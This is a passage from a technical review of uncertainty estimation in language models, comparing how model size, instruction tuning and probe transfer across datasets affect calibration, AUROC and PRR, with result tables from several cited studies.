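Gemma 2B beats Gemma 7B with DegMat but loses to it with sequence probability, so the direction of the size effect depends on the method. With Falcon, it depends on the dataset. The smaller model, Falcon 11B, is far ahead on science questions (SciQ) but behind on trivia. It is also the newer of the two, so its advantage on SciQ may have little to do with size.

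AUROC can also fall because larger models make different errors. They tend to answer the easier questions correctly and may make their remaining mistakes with high confidence, such as when they repeat common misconceptions from their training data. These mistakes are harder to detect with an uncertainty score, even on the same dataset. Questions with several correct answers are a separate problem. Tomov and colleagues found that semantic entropy became more informative with model size on ordinary trivia, but less so on questions with several correct answers.

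### Methods that need a capable model

Self-assessment is the clearest example of a method that fails on small models. In tests by Tao and colleagues, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence rose across the Gemma 3 series, from 0.513 with 1 billion parameters (barely above the 0.5 expected by chance) to 0.616 with 4 billion, 0.678 with 12 billion and 0.718 with 27 billion.

Self-assessment does not start to work at any single model size. The first version of Mistral 7B had an AUROC of 0.495 for its stated confidence, while the newer and smaller Qwen3 4B had 0.691. P(True) worked well for Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA but failed for Llama 3.2 3B, a model of similar size. Ou and colleagues attribute such differences to how well a model can reflect on its own output, which varies between families as well as with size. Very large models seem to have an advantage. Goloburda and colleagues, for example,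 found that verbalized confidence worked much better on single-answer questions with Llama 3.3 70B than with Llama 3.1 8B.

Consistency methods work on much smaller models. DegMat did well on TriviaQA even with Llama 3.2 1B, and agreement between samples was somewhat informative even with Qwen3 0.6B. These methods only require the model to answer the question several times, whereas self-assessment also requires it to judge its answer, which a small model may do badly even when it can answer the question. Consistency methods still improved with model size in the Qwen3 series, so a result from a small model may understate how well they work on a large one.

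A more accurate model can have less useful scores. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning gave the right answer in 91.5% of the responses that Tao and colleagues could score, but its AUROCs on the three single-response scores were only 0.58 to 0.64. Qwen3 30B-A3B with reasoning was less accurate, at 86.1%, but had an AUROC of 0.79 on all three.

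## Paired tests before and after instruction tuning

Two models of the same size can also differ in their training after pretraining. A base model has only learned to predict text. To turn it into a chat model, developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues the same kind of training on instructions paired with good replies. Preference training then moves the model towards replies that people or a reward model prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common version, raises the probability of a preferred reply relative to a rejected one. The term "instruction tuning" often covers both stages. Developers release many models in both base and tuned versions, so researchers can compare the two with the same architecture and pretraining.

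### Why tuning sharpens probabilities

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both use the logarithmic scoring rule, which gives the lowest expected loss when the model's probabilities match the true rates. Suppose that on questions with two possible answers, the model's top answer is right 60% of the time. If the model gives that answer a probability of 0.7, its expected loss is 0.696, compared with 0.673 at a probability of 0.6. Training therefore pushes the probability towards the true rate.

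Rewarding a model for correct answers pushes it toward overconfidence. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the model's preferred answer is right 60% of the time, and a correct answer earns one point. Always giving the preferred answer earns an average of 0.60 points per question, while giving it 60% of the time and the other answer 40% of the time earns only 0.52. The model therefore scores best by putting all its probability on the preferred answer, which makes it 100% confident but only 60% accurate. The real shift is smaller because developers usually limit how far training can move the model from its starting point.

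In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) developed the first half of this argument into a theory. It predicts that a base model will be calibrated if it can estimate, before writing the first token, how its answers would be distributed. Without that estimate, the model can't make the correction that would lower its loss. To test the theory, the researchers sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the confidence. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, while many tuned models were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the base and SFT-only versions were better. On mathematics, base models were no longer well calibrated when they wrote out their reasoning. Their most common final answer was then almost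 always right, but it often led the others by only a small margin.

Sharper probabilities should hurt the calibration of sequence probability, but they need not hurt its ranking. If tuning raises the probabilities of the answers to two questions from 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.90 and 0.98, their order stays the same. Consistency methods are more likely to lose the ranking, because two questions with unanimous samples get the same score. Ten samples would all give the preferred answer 0.6% of the time on the first question and 11% on the second before tuning, and 35% and 82% of the time after it. Self-assessment might improve, because tuning teaches a model to follow requests such as "state your confidence".

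### Separating the training from the chat format

A tuned model normally receives its input in a chat format, which marks the text as coming from the user or the assistant. Most comparisons with a base model therefore change the prompt as well as the training. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two by running each tuned model both with and without the format. They used Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion) on MMLU, and measured the confidence in all four options of each question, not just the chosen one. These are the ECEs, averaged over the six models:

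| Source of the confidence | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Verbal label, "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Most of the increase in ECE came from the tuning itself. For token probabilities, tuning alone added 0.13 to the ECE and the chat format added another 0.03, while accuracy rose by 3.7 and 1.1 percentage points, respectively. The increase from tuning ranged from 0.02 on Llama 3.1 70B to 0.32 on Gemma 3 4B. The chat format, however, lowered the ECE of P(True) on three of the six models.

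The format has a larger effect when it determines whose answer the model is judging. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the assistant's message or the user's, then measured the model's confidence in it. When the answer appeared to be the model's own, average confidence was higher by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with verbal labels, and ECE was higher by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively. GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, and its ECE rose by 0.08 to 0.11.

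The researchers call this ownership bias and recommend presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it. This is easy to do, but it may not help anyone find errors. Lowering every confidence score improves an overconfident model's calibration even if right and wrong answers remain just as hard to tell apart. The study did not measure AUROC, which shows how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

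### Confidence rises more reliably than accuracy

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared base and tuned versions of three models on MMLU, ARC-Easy (school science) and CommonsenseQA, all multiple-choice. They measured the entropy over the answer options, scaled from 0 to 1, and asked each model how likely its chosen answer was to be right. They also had it write five explanations per question and measured how much the wording differed between them. The table averages the three datasets:

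| Model | Accuracy | Entropy | Stated confidence | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, stated confidence | Variety of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 79% | 0.31 | 46% | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | 79% | 0.11 | 56% | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 66% | 0.54 | 70% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 71% | 0.24 | 93% | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
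| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 72% | 0.39 | 48% | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 76% | 0.28 | 91% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.74 |

In all nine pairings of model and dataset, tuning lowered the entropy, raised the stated confidence and increased the ECE of the token probabilities. The ECE of stated confidence fell in six of the nine.

Those six improvements are weak evidence that the models became better at recognizing their errors. On ARC-Easy, both versions of Llama answered 82.2% of the questions correctly. The base version's average stated confidence was 49.2%, and its ECE was 0.33, equal to the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy. The tuned version was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.085, because its average stated confidence of 90.4% was closer to its accuracy.

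This also explains why Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuning made stated confidence worse. They asked about every option, three quarters of which were wrong, so a general rise in confidence increased the error. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the chosen answer, which was usually right, so the same rise often reduced the error.

### Less varied answers

In all nine pairings, the tuned model's explanations resembled one another more closely than the untuned version's did. On CommonsenseQA, the difference remained when the researchers compared only questions that both versions answered the same way and cut the explanations to equal length. It was then 0.07 for Mistral, 0.04 for Qwen and 0.01 for Llama. The measure counts shared wording, so the result is most relevant to lexical similarity. A score that compares meanings might be less affected.

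In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured how much a model's answers to the same question varied. Liu used 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, with ten answers per question and a limit of 40 tokens per answer, and grouped the answers by the pairs of adjacent characters they shared. All ten answers fell into one group on 1% of the questions with base Qwen3 14B and on 28.5% with the tuned version. The average number of groups dropped from 9.3 to 3.6.

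The size of this effect depends heavily on the model, the token limit and how answers are grouped. All ten answers fell into one group on 5.5% of the questions for the tuned Llama 3.2 3B and on 1% for the tuned Mistral 7B. Raising the limit to 200 tokens cut the rate for Qwen from 32% to 8% on a subset of 50 questions. Grouping by entailment, the usual method for semantic entropy, gave rates of 6% to 9% on the 200 questions.

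Liu blames DPO more than SFT. In one series of models built on Mistral 7B, the share of questions with a single group rose from 0% to 1.5% after SFT and 4% after DPO. But the average number of groups fell about equally at the two stages, from 9.3 to 8.6 and then 8.0. In the Tulu 3 series, built on Llama 3.1 8B, preference training left the number of groups close to the base model's. The training recipe therefore seems to matter more than DPO itself.

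When all sampled answers to a question fall into one meaning group, semantic entropy is zero. It therefore cannot rank such questions against each other, though it still ranks them as less uncertain than questions with mixed answers. On all 790 TruthfulQA questions, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.60 with instruction-tuned Qwen3, compared with 0.54 and 0.55 for two simple versions of semantic entropy. A consistency score modelled on SelfCheckGPT reached 0.59, so the reduced variety of answers did not put every consistency method at a disadvantage.

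Liu did not measure these AUROCs for the base model, whose answers may have varied too much rather than too little. Every ten answers formed 9.3 groups on average, and semantic entropy averaged 2.16 out of a possible 2.30, which left little room to separate one question from another. Some loss of variety could even help semantic entropy.

### Asking tuned models for a number

The idea of asking a tuned model to state its confidence goes back to *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, which found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained with human feedback. Asking the model offered a way around the damage that tuning does to the calibration of token probabilities, and it also worked without access to those probabilities.

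Later tests have been less favourable to stated confidence. In experiments by Proskurina and colleagues, the tuned models' stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.25, against 0.13 for their token probabilities. It never had the lower ECE and tied only once, for Llama on ARC-Easy. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a larger gap, 0.61 against 0.22, but they asked about each option separately. This put stated confidence at a disadvantage because a model can state 80% for all four options, while the token probabilities for those options cannot total more than 100%.

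Both tests used multiple-choice questions, where the probability of a letter directly measures the model's preference for that option. The probability of a free-form answer also depends on its wording, so stated confidence may compare better with probability on free-form questions.

Across 80 models, Tao and colleagues found that confidence inferred from hedging words such as "probably" did about 10% better than the next-best method on both AUROC and ECE. Part of that lead came from small models that failed to follow instructions.

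### Lower entropy but larger prediction sets

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) tested Pythia, a family of base models, and Dolly, an instruction-tuned version of Pythia. The models had to decide whether sentences from medical abstracts stated a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship.

| Model | Accuracy | Entropy (maximum 1.39) | ECE |
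|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 7B | 25.1% | 1.32 | 0.13 |
| Dolly 7B | 24.0% | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Pythia 12B | 23.1% | 1.32 | 0.15 |
| Dolly 12B | 21.2% | 0.53 | 0.56 |

Random guessing would get about 25% right. Pythia is well calibrated only because it spreads its probability almost evenly over the options. Dolly is just as inaccurate but more confident, so tuning clearly added confidence without adding knowledge. This comparison can't show how tuning affects the ranking of answers, because neither version could do the task.

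In contrast, Ye and colleagues concluded that tuning tends to increase uncertainty. They compared base and chat versions of Llama 2, Yi, DeepSeek and Falcon, and in nearly every case the chat version had larger prediction sets, the lists of options needed to include the right one 90% of the time. For Llama 2, the increase was larger when the chat version was prompted in the chat format than when it was given the base model's prompt.

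The two findings are compatible because entropy and set size measure different things. Suppose that before tuning, six options have probabilities of 0.70, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and the threshold for entering the set is 0.10. The entropy is 1.04 and the set contains two options. After tuning, the probabilities are 0.97, 0.02, 0.006, 0.002, 0.001 and 0.001, and the entropy falls to 0.16. But if the tuned model often gives the right option a probability of just 0.001 when it makes a mistake, the threshold must drop to 0.001 to keep coverage at 90%, and all six options enter the set.

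Uniform sharpening would not make the sets larger. When Ye and colleagues varied the temperature of InternLM 7B, which sharpens or flattens all its distributions in the same way, the set sizes stayed fairly stable because the threshold moved with the probabilities. The larger sets after tuning therefore suggest that some right options also became less probable relative to wrong ones. Lower accuracy would explain this for Llama 2 in the chat format. But with the base model's prompt, the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B were more accurate than the base versions and still had larger sets.

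### Calibration or ranking?

Rescaling can repair poor calibration but not poor ranking, so it matters whether instruction tuning harms one or the other. The paired studies clearly show that tuning harms the calibration of token probabilities, but none of them compares AUROC before and after tuning, so they don't show whether ranking also suffers. The larger prediction sets suggest that it might, but they depend on how the model ranks options, which is different from ranking its chosen answers by their chance of being wrong. Ielanskyi and colleagues provide some evidence that tuning doesn't harm ranking, since every uncertainty method they tested did poorly on base models.

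Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets. Most were overconfident, and the more accurate models were not significantly better calibrated. But in the stronger models, the probability of the chosen letter tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.82 for Llama 3 70B and 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo. Falcon 7B averaged 0.52, close to chance. The study didn't test base models, so it can't show how much ranking ability tuning removed, but it does show that tuned models can still rank answers well.

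That information is usable even when the probabilities are not calibrated. Plaut and colleagues used just 20 graded questions to choose a threshold below which a model should decline to answer. Using this threshold substantially improved scores when wrong answers lost points.

Consistency scores may be harder to repair. Questions whose samples all agree get the same score, so rescaling cannot separate the correct answers from the wrong ones.

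## Transfer tests: which methods hold up on unfamiliar data

Rescaling curves, rejection thresholds and probes all depend on graded answers collected in advance, but a user's next question may be quite unlike the ones in that collection. Transfer tests simulate this mismatch by fitting a method on one dataset and testing it on another. Sequence probability and the consistency methods require fitting only a threshold, so most transfer tests focus on probes.

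### What a probe can learn by mistake

A probe learns whatever pattern in the activations best separates right answers from wrong ones in its training data. That pattern may have little to do with error in general. Suppose the training questions ask for capitals and dates, and the model usually gets the capitals right and the dates wrong. Dates make up 90% of its wrong answers but only 10% of its right ones. A probe that detects only whether the answer is a number then has an AUROC of 0.90. It does equally well on new questions from the same source, because they contain the same mixture. On arithmetic problems every answer is a number, so the probe gives them all the same score and its AUROC falls to 0.5.

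Real datasets contain similar shortcuts. When Stacey and colleagues plotted the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, the answers fell into two groups, one with only "yes" or "no" and the other with an explanation as well. The bare answers had low AlignScores, so a probe trained on this dataset can improve its predictions by detecting whether there is an explanation, but that would not help it with trivia.

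*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) found that probes trained on some tasks failed on others, and offered two possible explanations. Each probe may have learned peculiarities of its own dataset, in which case training on many tasks could bring out a shared signal of error, or there may be no shared signal. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) supports the second explanation. Probes trained separately on different tasks were largely dissimilar and relied on few of the same features, and combining several of them did not make them transfer reliably.

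However, the hidden states still reflect correctness on new data, and they do so differently in each dataset. Stacey and colleagues fitted linear models that predict AlignScore from the hidden states. On TriviaQA, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the actual scores when the models were trained on TriviaQA answers, and about 0.27 when they were trained on answers from other datasets. On PubMedQA, the same change lowered the correlation from 0.35 to slightly below zero. But linear probes worked when trained on each dataset separately.

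### Five distances from the training data

Stacey and colleagues built a test framework, ProbeDrift, to measure how quickly probes fail as the data change. Every probe in the main comparison learns from 1,800 answers with AlignScore labels. For a test on TriviaQA, those answers come from one of five sources:

1. TriviaQA's own training questions.
2. Nine other datasets with 200 answers each, including SciQ, CoQA, MMLU and three sets of summaries. This is the leave-one-out setting.
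3. One dataset from the same task, MedQUAD, which contains medical questions.
4. Three summarization datasets with 600 answers each.
5. One summarization dataset, SamSum, which contains summaries of chat conversations.

The strongest simple probe is SAPLMA, a small neural network that reads hidden states. Uhead is a small transformer that reads attention weights and token probabilities, and SATRMD is a probe based on relative Mahalanobis distances. These are the PRRs for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA, where answers average about two words:

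| Method | Same dataset | Leave-one-out | MedQUAD only | Three summary sets | SamSum only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| SAPLMA, final layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Uhead, one layer | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| SATRMD | 0.47 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

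Sequence probability has the same PRR in every column because it involves no training and the test questions don't change. The best probes beat it by 0.06 when trained on 1,800 labelled answers from the test dataset, but trail it by at least 0.11 when trained on answers from any other dataset. On Gemma 2 9B, the middle-layer probe trails sequence probability even when trained on the test dataset, with a PRR of 0.58 against 0.64. Its PRR falls to between 0.11 and 0.35 when it is trained on other datasets.

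The five settings do not form a strict order of difficulty. On both models, training on MedQUAD hurts SAPLMA more than training on summaries does, even though MedQUAD consists of questions and answers, so two datasets for the same task can have little in common.

The table's figures each come from a single training run and may slightly overstate the probes' performance. Stacey and colleagues repeated some of the runs with five random seeds on SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA. The average PRR of middle-layer SAPLMA on Llama was 0.31 in the leave-one-out setting and 0.22 after training on a different task, compared with 0.36 and 0.30 in the single run. Quadrupling the number of training answers raised the single-run figures only to 0.40 and 0.32.

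The size of the drop depends partly on the grader. When GPT-5 rather than AlignScore graded the short answers, the middle-layer probe's score fell from 0.68 on its own dataset to 0.55 in the leave-one-out setting, and then to between 0.31 and 0.48. Exact match and ROUGE-L gave results similar to AlignScore's.

### Long answers and the choice of labels

On PubMedQA and two sets of news summaries, where answers average 37 words, only a probe trained on the matching dataset works. The probe, middle-layer SAPLMA, has a PRR of 0.32 on both Llama and Gemma. Sequence probability has a PRR of −0.01 on Llama and −0.10 on Gemma, and the best untrained scores, DegMat and EigV, reach 0.10 and 0.07. When the training data change, the probe loses its advantage, and its PRR falls to between 0.03 and 0.12 on Llama and between −0.05 and 0.10 on Gemma.

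This result depends heavily on who labels the answers. Stacey and colleagues trained SAPLMA on labels from either AlignScore or GPT-5 and then scored it with each of them. These are the PRRs on PubMedQA with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training labels | Test labels | Same dataset | Leave-one-out | Three summary sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
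| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

A probe trained on GPT-5's labels can't predict AlignScore even on the same dataset, so the two graders must often give different scores to the same answers. The bare yes-or-no answers are a likely cause, because AlignScore rates them low, while a judge that compares an answer with the reference can accept a correct "yes". If so, the failure on long answers is partly due to the labels.

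When GPT-5 supplies both sets of labels, the probe keeps a useful part of its ranking ability on new data. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one dataset and one model, and GPT-5's biases may inflate it.

The choice of training labels matters less for short answers. On SciQ and TriviaQA, training on GPT-5 labels instead of AlignScore labels raised the leave-one-out PRR from 0.52 to 0.56 when AlignScore graded the answers, and from 0.61 to 0.72 when GPT-5 graded them.

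### Layers and tokens

Two design choices that barely matter on familiar data make a large difference on unfamiliar data. Stacey and colleagues varied which layer SAPLMA reads and which tokens it uses. These are PRRs averaged over six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and over SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA:

| Input to the probe | Same dataset | Leave-one-out | Three summary sets |
|---|---|---|---|
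| Middle layer, average over answer tokens | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Middle layer, last answer token | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Final layer, average over answer tokens | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

A developer who tested only on the same dataset would see a difference of at most 0.04 and might choose the final layer, as many earlier papers did. The final layer may transfer poorly because its activations mostly serve to predict the next token, and so depend more on the format of the answer. On Qwen2.5 3B, however, a layer somewhat after the middle transferred better than the middle one.

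The design of the classifier matters less than its inputs. Adding or removing layers in SAPLMA, or replacing it with a transformer, hardly changed transfer performance. A linear probe trained by gradient descent did about as well. Computing the probe's weights with an exact formula instead lowered its PRR after training on summaries from 0.26 to 0.05. The probe had thousands of activations as inputs but only 1,800 answers to train on, so the exact solution may fit chance patterns in the training data that gradient descent does not.

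None of these choices makes the probe outperform sequence probability on short answers from new data. Stacey and colleagues therefore also propose Hybrid Back-Off, which relies more on sequence probability the less familiar a question is.

### Thousands of activations or three numbers

If probes fail because they can fit too many dataset-specific patterns, giving them fewer inputs might help. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of input under the same conditions, using five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets of short factual, yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. Each dataset supplied roughly 1,000 answers, 80% of which were used to train a linear probe.

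Some inputs were raw, such as the hidden states averaged over tokens and layers, or the lookback ratio, which measures how much each attention head attends to the prompt rather than to the text generated so far. Others summarized the network's activity in a few numbers. The smallest useful one, Internal Variance, consists of two measures of how much the hidden states differ from layer to layer, plus the mean token entropy.

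| Input | AUROC, same dataset | AUROC, other dataset in the group | AUROC, other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean hidden state | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Attention to recent tokens | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Internal Variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

The first column of figures averages all five models, while the transfer results are for Qwen3 8B alone, so small differences between the columns mean little. But it is still clear that raw inputs perform best on familiar data and lose most of their value when the question format changes, while the performance of Internal Variance hardly drops.

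Srey and colleagues conclude that compressed inputs are more robust. Their results support this mainly for Internal Variance, because the ten highest token probabilities transfer to another group worse than the mean hidden state does. On Gemma 3 12B, the ranking of the inputs changed substantially, and no input was best throughout.

Internal Variance also has a weakness that the average hides. Each of its two layer measures is a single number, and a probe trained on only one of them learns little more than whether high values indicate right or wrong answers. Srey and colleagues found that this direction can flip from one training set to another. One of the two measures, used alone, had an AUROC of 0.53 on its own dataset but 0.66 on other groups. They warn that this is not a real improvement, because the probe had learned an unreliable direction on its own dataset and happened to learn a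 better one on the others. The same instability could affect Internal Variance, though the entropy it includes may make it more stable.

Fitting a probe can worsen a score that needs no training. After the researchers fitted a probe to mean token entropy, its AUROC on Qwen3 8B was worse than chance, at 0.39 on other datasets in the same group and 0.42 on other groups. Entropy on its own is usually at least somewhat informative on short questions, so the fitted mapping had probably reversed it. The study also has no direct equivalent of sequence probability, the score that won in ProbeDrift. Its "Max. Seq. Prob." input averages the highest token probability at each position, so it is closer to perplexity. The results therefore don't show whether Internal Variance would beat sequence probability.

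Srey and colleagues reach the same conclusion about labels as Stacey and colleagues, with a clearer check against human labels. For 100 of Qwen3 8B's answers to SciQ questions, AlignScore with a cut-off of 0.5 matched a human annotator's labels 60% of the time, and a Gemini judge matched them 94%. On TriviaQA, the figures were 87% and 98%. AlignScore's low agreement on SciQ suggests some caution about the exact PRRs in ProbeDrift, although Stacey and colleagues used the continuous score and found that it ordered pairs of SciQ answers well.

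The two studies disagree about complex probes. Srey and colleagues found that neural networks with more capacity generally transferred worse than linear probes.

### From quiz questions to open-ended text

Graded quiz answers are cheap, while labels for long texts are expensive, so a probe trained on the first and usable on the second would be valuable. Srey and colleagues trained linear probes on about 7,000 answers from all seven datasets and tested them on single claims in texts about people, books, cities, films and other subjects. For comparison, they trained other probes on 256 claims from biographies. These are AUROCs averaged over eight sets of texts that none of the probes had seen:

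| Score | Training labels | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | None | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | None | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Internal Variance | Quiz answers | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Internal Variance | Biography claims | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Last hidden state | Quiz answers | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Last hidden state | Biography claims | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

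The Internal Variance probe, which uses three numbers per claim, again transfers better than a probe on the full hidden state on Qwen and Llama. Srey and colleagues describe the pretrained probes as a practical starting point because they need no labels from the new domain and no extra samples. But mean token entropy doesn't need those or quiz answers, and it does at least as well on all three models. Since entropy is one of the probe's three numbers, it may explain much of the probe's success.

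Training on similar text helps only while the subject stays the same. On Qwen, the hidden-state probe trained on biography claims had an AUROC of 0.78 on other claims from the same set and averaged 0.62 on the other sets. Part of this drop may come from the labels, because the judge, GPT-5.4 mini, had reference texts for that set of biographies but not for the other subjects. Some sets also contained few errors, such as Gemma's texts about books, which had only about 29 wrong claims, too few to rank the methods on that subject.

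*SeSE* also compares a trained classifier with scores that need no labels. To compute its own score, it links ten sampled answers in a network according to how strongly they entail one another, arranges them in a hierarchy of groups, and measures the entropy of that hierarchy. Answers that differ only in detail then count as less uncertain than answers that conflict. For example, the score is 1.60 bits when a model's samples place Einstein's birth in "Ulm, Germany", "Baden-Württemberg, Germany" and "Germany", and 2.05 bits when they name Ulm, Bern and Vienna in similar proportions. Ordinary semantic entropy is about the same in both cases.

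SeSE's trained competitor is a classifier that reads final hidden states. Averaged over five question sets, the classifier's AUROC was 0.66 on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.68 on Llama 3.1 70B and 0.73 on each of two Qwen3 models. SeSE scored 0.73 and 0.83 on the Llama models and 0.83 and 0.80 on the Qwen3 models. Plain semantic entropy also beat the classifier on every model except Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier on a middle layer might have come closer to SeSE, since final layers did poorly in ProbeDrift.

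### Why some papers report strong transfer

Several papers reach far more optimistic conclusions about probes. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained probes on many varied datasets and concluded that models share one representation of truthfulness across tasks. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) describes two other approaches that transfer better, which are training on 40 datasets and training the probe to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. By contrast, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) tested probes on datasets they weren't trained on and, according to Stacey and colleagues, found that the probes rarely beat untrained baselines.

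Much of this conflict comes from differences in how closely the test data resembled the training data. In a leave-one-out test, the training mixture can still contain datasets similar to the test set. A probe tested on SciQ, for example, has been trained on TriviaQA, CoQA and MMLU. On Llama 3.1 8B, one hybrid of a density probe and sequence probability had a PRR of 0.59 on short answers in the leave-one-out setting, slightly better than sequence probability and the only such win in ProbeDrift. When the hybrid was trained on MedQUAD alone, its PRR was −0.14. The leave-one-out test by itself could therefore have made the method seem robust.

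The results of Srey and colleagues are consistent with the same account. Their probes transferred well between TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA, which all ask for short facts, but lost much more performance between groups of datasets. Stacey and colleagues would also count MedQUAD to TriviaQA as transfer within one task, but the middle-layer probe on Llama had a PRR of only 0.46 on TriviaQA after training on MedQUAD, compared with 0.74 after training on TriviaQA itself.

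Weak baselines explain some of the remaining disagreement. Stacey and colleagues list seven earlier papers whose methods beat their baselines on new data. None included both a score from token probabilities and a plain probe on a middle layer as baselines. A new probe can therefore look robust because the methods it was compared with were worse.

Some papers also created their own test data. The original tests of Uhead used synthetic texts from several domains, and Uhead transferred well between them. It did not transfer well in ProbeDrift, but that comparison is not entirely fair because Uhead was designed for single claims and Stacey and colleagues applied it to whole answers.

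*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) adds a few trainable vectors to the prompt so that the hidden states carry more information about whether an answer is correct. With Gemma 3 12B, the researchers trained on two datasets and tested on a third. The gain was clear only when TriviaQA was the test set, and they present the method mainly for use on familiar data.

ProbeDrift doesn't rule out that training on 40 datasets with more answers would produce a better probe. It never used more than nine datasets at a time, and with nine, its total of 1,800 answers included only 200 from each.

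### When the threshold moves

Even a score that requires no training needs a threshold for accepting or rejecting answers, and that threshold must be fitted to data. A score can rank answers equally well on two datasets and still need a different threshold on each. Suppose a wrong mathematics solution has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.05, giving a sequence probability of 0.007. A wrong trivia answer has three tokens with a probability of 0.6 each, giving a sequence probability of 0.22. A threshold of 0.05 would reject the mathematics error but accept the trivia error. AUROC and PRR would not reveal this problem if calculated separately for each dataset.

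Bakman and colleagues tested how well thresholds for 19 methods transfer between datasets, using Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini. They set the thresholds on 500 graded questions from either TriviaQA, Natural Questions (also short factual questions) or GSM8K (mathematics problems), then tested them on 1,000 TriviaQA questions.

Their metric, average recall error, starts from a target recall r\*, the share of wrong answers that the system should catch. The researchers find the threshold that achieves r\* on the first dataset and measure the recall r that it achieves on the test set. They repeat this for targets from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001 and average the differences:

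average recall error = mean of |r\* − r| over all targets

For example, suppose five wrong answers in the first dataset have uncertainties of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. To catch 80% of them, the system must flag every answer with an uncertainty of 0.4 or more. If the wrong answers in the test set have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the same threshold catches only 60% of them, so the error at this target is 0.20. The average error over all targets is at most 0.5, which occurs when all the thresholds catch every wrong answer or all of them catch none.

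These are the average recall errors on TriviaQA for some of the methods:

| Method | Llama: TriviaQA | Llama: Natural Questions | Llama: GSM8K | GPT-4o mini: TriviaQA | GPT-4o mini: Natural Questions | GPT-4o mini: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| MARS | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.040 |
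| Average log-probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.055 | 0.035 | 0.049 |
| DegMat | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.169 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.142 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 | 0.123 | 0.163 | 0.200 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.142 |
| SAPLMA | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 | – | – | – |
| LARS | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.289 |

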